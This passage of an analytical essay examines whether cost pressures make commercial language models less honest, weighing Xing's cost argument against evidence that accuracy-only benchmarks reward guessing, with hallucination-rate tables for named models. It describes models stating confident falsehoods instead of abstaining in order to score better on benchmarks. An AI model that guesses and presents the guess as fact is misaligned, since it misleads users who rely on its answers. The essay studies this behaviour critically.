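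List prices for small models have kept falling in 2026. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's output price fell from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens on 30 July. OpenAI has since listed its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50. At that price, nine more short samples cost about 0.03 cents, so computing cost is rarely a good reason to skip checking with a small model.

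### What providers charge for speed

Providers also sell faster and slower service, so developers can work out the price of latency. Anthropic charges twice as much for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times quicker. Suppose a 1,000-token reply normally takes 20 seconds. Fast mode would save up to 12 seconds for an extra $0.04, which is worth buying if the user's time is worth more than about $12 an hour.

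Waiting longer saves much less per hour. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. This saves less than $0.02 on the same reply, or about $0.002 per hour of waiting.

Zellinger and Thomson's formula assigns the same cost to every second of delay, which may not match how people experience waiting. A user might not notice one extra second but give up after thirty, and might not care whether an overnight job takes six hours or eight. A developer can account for this by replacing *Lt* with a cost that rises sharply around the point where users leave.

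### What the prices leave out

Because *E* is what the deploying organisation would pay to avoid an error, it includes harm to other people only if that harm also hurts the organisation, for instance through a lawsuit or lost customers. The malpractice estimate has this problem, since it measures doctors' payouts for errors and not the harm to patients. A regulator that cared about patients would set *E* higher and might choose a different system.

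Average costs can also hide rare, very large losses. Suppose one question in 10,000 leads to an error that costs $50,000. These errors would add $5 to the average cost per question, far more than every other cost in the worked example. Yet a test on 250 questions, the number in Zellinger and Thomson's cascade experiments, would have a 97.5% chance of containing none of them. Even a correct average may not be enough for a small organisation, because one such loss could bankrupt it before the savings on other questions made up for it.

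Zellinger and Thomson allow for uncertainty about prices. They suggest finding the best model for a range of prices, or averaging over plausible prices. This helps when a developer knows roughly what errors cost, but not when nobody has noticed the errors.

Users always notice when a system says "I don't know", but they may not notice a wrong birthday or drug dose. A company that sets its prices from complaints will therefore tend to overprice abstentions relative to errors. Suppose an error costs $2 but users notice only one in four, so the company estimates the cost at $0.50. If abstentions also cost $0.50, the company would choose plain answers, because its estimate is below the $0.84 break-even price. At the true price of $2, plain answers cost about $0.40 per question and ten samples about $0.24.

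## Do cost pressures make AI systems less honest?

A company that learns about errors only from complaints has a reason to let its system guess. Wei Xing made a broader argument about business incentives in a September 2025 article that Live Science republished from The Conversation. Xing argues that estimating uncertainty takes much more computation than guessing, because a model has to evaluate several possible answers, and that users would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". Because consumer products dominate AI companies' priorities, Xing expects companies to keep favouring quick, confident answers, and hallucinations to persist.

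Xing makes an exception for work where mistakes are expensive, such as chip design, financial trading and medical diagnosis. The break-even prices in the previous section support that exception, which leaves open whether cost makes systems less honest in everyday use.

Xing also calls hallucinations mathematically inevitable. OpenAI denies this, because a model can abstain. The theorem behind the dispute appears in the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues:

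$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of a model's generated texts that contain errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate when researchers use its probabilities to sort texts into valid and erroneous ones. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ is the calibration gap described earlier. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and the theorem allows this because such a model has a large δ. The theorem therefore limits models that closely imitate their training text, but developers can still train them to abstain afterwards. The factor of two comes from the sorting test, in which half of the texts are erroneous. Xing wrongly attributes it to mistakes that build up word by word.

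### Does estimating uncertainty cost much more?

Honest answering takes more computation if a system draws ten samples or runs a long reasoning check. But the probes that Phillips and colleagues tested gave most of the benefit of ten extra samples with almost no extra computation per answer, and a model trained to abstain needs none. Abstaining can even reduce computation, as it did when Gu and colleagues trained models to stop once they noticed missing information. Xing expects clarifying questions to multiply the computation, but the one in the earlier example added only about 0.7*c*.

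The premise is more accurate for errors that a model repeats with high confidence. Finding these errors usually takes a different model or a web search, and a single search used about 11*c* of compute in the earlier example.

Xing adds that guessing will remain relatively cheap however far hardware costs fall. This is right for repeated sampling, but a company's decision depends on the absolute cost as well as the relative cost, and nine extra short samples from a small model already cost a small fraction of a cent.

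### Would users leave?

Xing asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of queries, and calls this figure a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's analysis of uncertainty in training data. The closest figure in that analysis is the hypothetical 20% error rate on birthdays described earlier. That rate covers only birthdays and doesn't measure how often users ask for obscure facts rather than, say, help with an email. If 10% of queries were requests for such facts and the model declined 30% of those, it would decline only 3% of all queries.

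Xing's evidence about users comes from an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City. Xing reports that people engage less with the project's display when it flags uncertain measurements than when it shows confident readings, even if those readings later prove wrong, but gives no figures. The system flags uncertainty in bad weather or while staff calibrate the equipment, so the flag isn't the only difference. Lower engagement with one display also doesn't show that people would abandon the service, particularly if the flag appeared on only a few readings.

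Public rankings of chatbots offer weak evidence in the other direction. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that Claude Opus models led most of the rankings on LMArena, where people compare models' replies head to head, while GPT-5.5 missed the top five on most of them. A few months earlier, Claude models had been the least likely to guess on a test of factual knowledge. This combination would be surprising if users strongly preferred bold guesses. But people choose replies for many reasons, including tone and layout, and the Claude models in the two comparisons were not all the same.

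Someone comparing two replies may also not know which one is true. They could prefer a confident falsehood that would drive a user away a week later, when the user discovered the mistake. To test Xing's premise properly, a company would have to give similar users the same model with different abstention thresholds and record how many were still using it months later.

### Guessing pays even when checking is free

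Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on the price of computation. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

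"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from leaderboards that were influential in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These included MMLU-Pro and GPQA (academic questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with invented facts.

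The survey covers only tests that leaderboards feature, and researchers have built others. HELM, a large collection of tests, includes some questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests of hallucination won't help much while accuracy remains the main score. One of their examples is SimpleQA, which companies often report by accuracy even though its creators did not intend that to be its main score.

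One proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the training reward from *Honesty over Accuracy* with a λ of 3, except that the prompt states the rule. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for an error.

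Kalai and colleagues call a question with a stated scoring rule an open rubric. They prefer it to a hidden penalty because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and when the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how much caution the examiner wants. A developer can also ask the same questions with different stated penalties and check whether the model adjusts.

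A short instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour. GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but 1.5% when the prompt stated that only right answers counted. Its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its accuracy rose by less than six percentage points. The instruction was therefore enough to remove nearly all of the model's earlier caution, which had little to do with the amount of computation available.

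The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers had already spent the compute on extra checking. Four leading models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the system gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results without a stated scoring rule. The error rates were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

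| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

On average, the check removed almost three wrong answers for every right one it withheld. Ignoring the computation it requires, it would be worthwhile if a wrong answer lost more than about 0.36 points. But it lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who chose between the two versions on accuracy would reject it even if it required no extra computation. Xing's explanation can't account for that choice.

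The computation was also fairly cheap, at $2,778.56 for the whole experiment. That is about three cents per question for each model and prompt, including both answers, the check and the grading. Most of the money went to the models' reasoning.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the agreement check improved every model's average score at every nonzero penalty tried. Abstaining makes no sense when wrong answers lose no points, so at zero penalty the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. This also improved every model's average score. That gain gives developers a reason to run a model twice, but it doesn't show that accuracy scoring can reward abstention.

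The experiment also doesn't show why companies trained their models as they did. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, which could stop choosing its models by accuracy without waiting for leaderboards to change. If OpenAI chooses by accuracy because customers compare leaderboard scores, commercial pressure is still part of the cause, but that pressure comes from competition for customers and would remain even if checking cost nothing.

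### Price and hallucination rate

If saving computation made models bluff, cheap models would guess more often than expensive ones when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, tracks this guessing with a test introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test measures both what models can recall and whether they abstain when they can't answer. The current version has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which models answer without search or other tools.

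The test's hallucination rate counts only questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly answered} + \text{declined}}$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is 10/40, or 25%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 10/70, or 14%. A weaker model that gets 10 right, gets 9 wrong and declines 81 has a hallucination rate of only 10%, but 47% of its answers are wrong. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1% on the previous version of the questions. A model can therefore get a low rate by abstaining often, even if it can answer few questions correctly.

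The next table uses November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The missing shares are calculated from each model's accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Some entries are only limits because the ranking's summary includes only the three highest net scores, and all are approximate because of rounding.

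| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 66% | at least 20% | at least 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68% | 22% | 69% |

Price doesn't explain these differences. Carbon and Opus 5.5 cost the same per short answer (see the previous section), but Opus guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Carbon on about a ninth. Command A+ had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists it among the cheapest models to run.

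The two Claude models' high hallucination rates partly reflect how many questions they answer correctly. If the model in the first example had correctly answered all 30 questions it declined, its hallucination rate would have been 100% instead of 25%, because its 10 errors would be the only questions left in the calculation. But Fable 5.1 also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, so the way the rate is calculated can't explain the whole gap between them.

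Some users would still be better off with Fable's guesses. Fable gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon, so it is more useful when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Guessing can help someone who will check the answer anyway, but it is honest only if the model says that it is guessing. The test doesn't separate guesses stated as fact from hedged ones, or errors the model could have recognized as doubtful from those it couldn't, so the hallucination rate is an imperfect measure of dishonesty.

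Companies' rankings on hallucination have also changed quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results of its reliability benchmark in November 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Larger models were more accurate but no less likely to guess, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score but a high hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower, even though running it through the index's tests cost less than half as much as running rival models.

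Such a large change between versions suggests that Google altered how it trained the model. The change came soon after a prominent test began publishing hallucination rates, which fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, but the timing alone doesn't show that the test caused it.

### Fast modes and free tiers

Models from different companies differ in many ways, so two versions from the same company make a better test. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon come close to such a test. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that both have the same price per token, and quotes Google as saying that Argon responds faster and uses fewer tokens per turn. If Xing's argument is right, Argon should bluff more.

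Argon answered at most 49% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for Carbon, but its hallucination rate was 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon. A company can therefore sell a faster model that is less accurate but more likely to abstain.

More effort didn't clearly help either. Artificial Analysis reported that on the earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort. Both settings use a lot of compute, so this comparison gives little evidence about the settings that use the least. *AbstentionBench* tested OpenAI's o1 across a wider range of effort settings, and the model's abstention rate showed no steady trend as effort rose.

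Free products should show the effect most clearly, because every extra token costs the provider money and earns nothing from the user. In *Claude 4.5 Haiku*, Anthropic advertised the model as fast and affordable enough for free tiers and customer-service chatbots. The Decoder reported that in the November 2025 results, the model was less likely to guess than far more expensive ones. Xing's argument implies the opposite for such a product.

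Artificial Analysis tests models through the interfaces that developers use, under fixed settings, so its results don't show how free and paid versions of the same chatbot compare. A consumer app may choose a different model or effort level for each question, add its own instructions and search the web, and the provider can change any of this without telling users. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of one app on the same day, then measure accuracy and hallucination rate separately. If the free version were less accurate but declined more questions, its users would get less help without the system being less honest.

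### Who pays for a check that nobody sees?

Flat-rate billing gives some providers a reason to run fewer checks. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 short questions. At Fable 5.2's list prices, plain answers would cost $0.84. Adding a short verifier call to each would cost another $0.48, nine more samples $7.56, and 1,024 reasoning tokens $12.29. The provider's own costs are probably lower than its list prices, but the methods would rank in the same order. A flat subscription can easily cover a quick check on every question, but it leaves much less room for repeated sampling or long reasoning.

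Developers who pay by the token, by contrast, pay for the extra samples and reasoning themselves, and the provider earns more when a model uses them. That removes the provider's reason to save tokens, but it doesn't necessarily reward accuracy. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) points out that an agent uses more tokens every time it fails and tries again, so the price per token is a poor measure of what a finished task costs. A provider could earn more from an agent that fails twice before succeeding than from one that succeeds the first time, at least until the customer compares total bills with a competitor's.

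Whether customers pay by the token or by subscription, they can't easily see how much checking took place. An answer that three models have verified can look the same as a first guess. Because OpenAI hides reasoning traces, developers can see how many tokens the model used but not whether it used them for checking. Subscribers may not even see the token count.

Users see every "I don't know" but not the errors that a check prevented, which makes it hard for a careful provider to charge more for its care. Independent tests help customers judge how a model behaves on average, but not whether a provider skipped a check on a particular answer during a busy hour. These are reasons to suspect that cost might reduce checking in subscription products, but they aren't evidence that any provider has reduced it.

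### Where caution sells

Some buyers already reward caution. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test in which models produce legal documents. Artificial Analysis explains that, under the current rules, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A model therefore can't raise its score by inventing a case to complete an otherwise good memo, but doing so is no worse than handing in nothing, since both score zero.

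General leaderboards have also begun to change since Kalai and colleagues' survey. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the company's main index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on it. The model with 60 right answers, 10 wrong and 30 declined would score 9.75 points, with 6 for accuracy and 3.75 for its hallucination rate of 25%. If it guessed on the 30 declined questions and got 6 right, it would get 6.6 points for accuracy but none for avoiding hallucinations, because its hallucination rate would rise to 100%. Its total would therefore fall by about a third.

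The reward has flaws. If the same model learned the right answers to all 30 declined questions, its score would fall to 9 points because of how the hallucination rate works. AA-Omniscience is also the only one of the index's nine tests that explicitly gives credit for abstaining. Still, a developer who wants to lead this index now has a reason to discourage wild guesses.

Companies also advertise low hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. This is a reason to prefer independent measurements, but it also suggests OpenAI expects customers to care about hallucination rates.

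Courts can make errors expensive even when customers don't notice them. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful false statements in its AI search summaries, treating them as the company's own statements. The summaries are a free consumer product, the kind for which Xing expects confident guessing to be profitable. It isn't yet clear whether courts elsewhere will rule the same way.

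In many other cases, the person who relied on the system pays for its mistake. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings that cited 15 nonexistent cases. Such penalties affect AI companies only indirectly, if lawyers start to demand systems that report when they can't find a case.

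Cautious business customers may also protect consumers. Anthropic marketed Haiku 4.5 for financial analysis as well as for free chatbots. If a company trains a model to abstain because banks or law firms want it to, the model's free users can also benefit, at almost no extra cost per answer. Consumer and high-stakes uses often share a model, although Xing treats them as separate markets.

### Is "systematically" justified?

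The evidence doesn't support the claim that cost pressure makes commercial systems systematically less honest. That would require cheaper or faster versions to give more unsupported answers across many products, even after allowing for what each model knows. Models at the same price behave very differently, some of the cheapest abstain readily, and Google's faster model gives unsupported answers less often than its slower one. Accuracy scoring is a better-supported explanation for unsupported answers, because it favours guessing even when the check has already been run, although nobody outside the companies can say how much it shaped any particular model.

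A narrower version of Xing's claim remains plausible. A subscription provider may well skip an expensive search or second model that would have exposed a confident error, since users can't tell whether either one ran. If the provider knew such errors were common and still presented the answers as reliable, the whole system would be less honest in the sense used here. Measuring this would require providers' records of which checks ran on which questions, and graded answers from each subscription tier.
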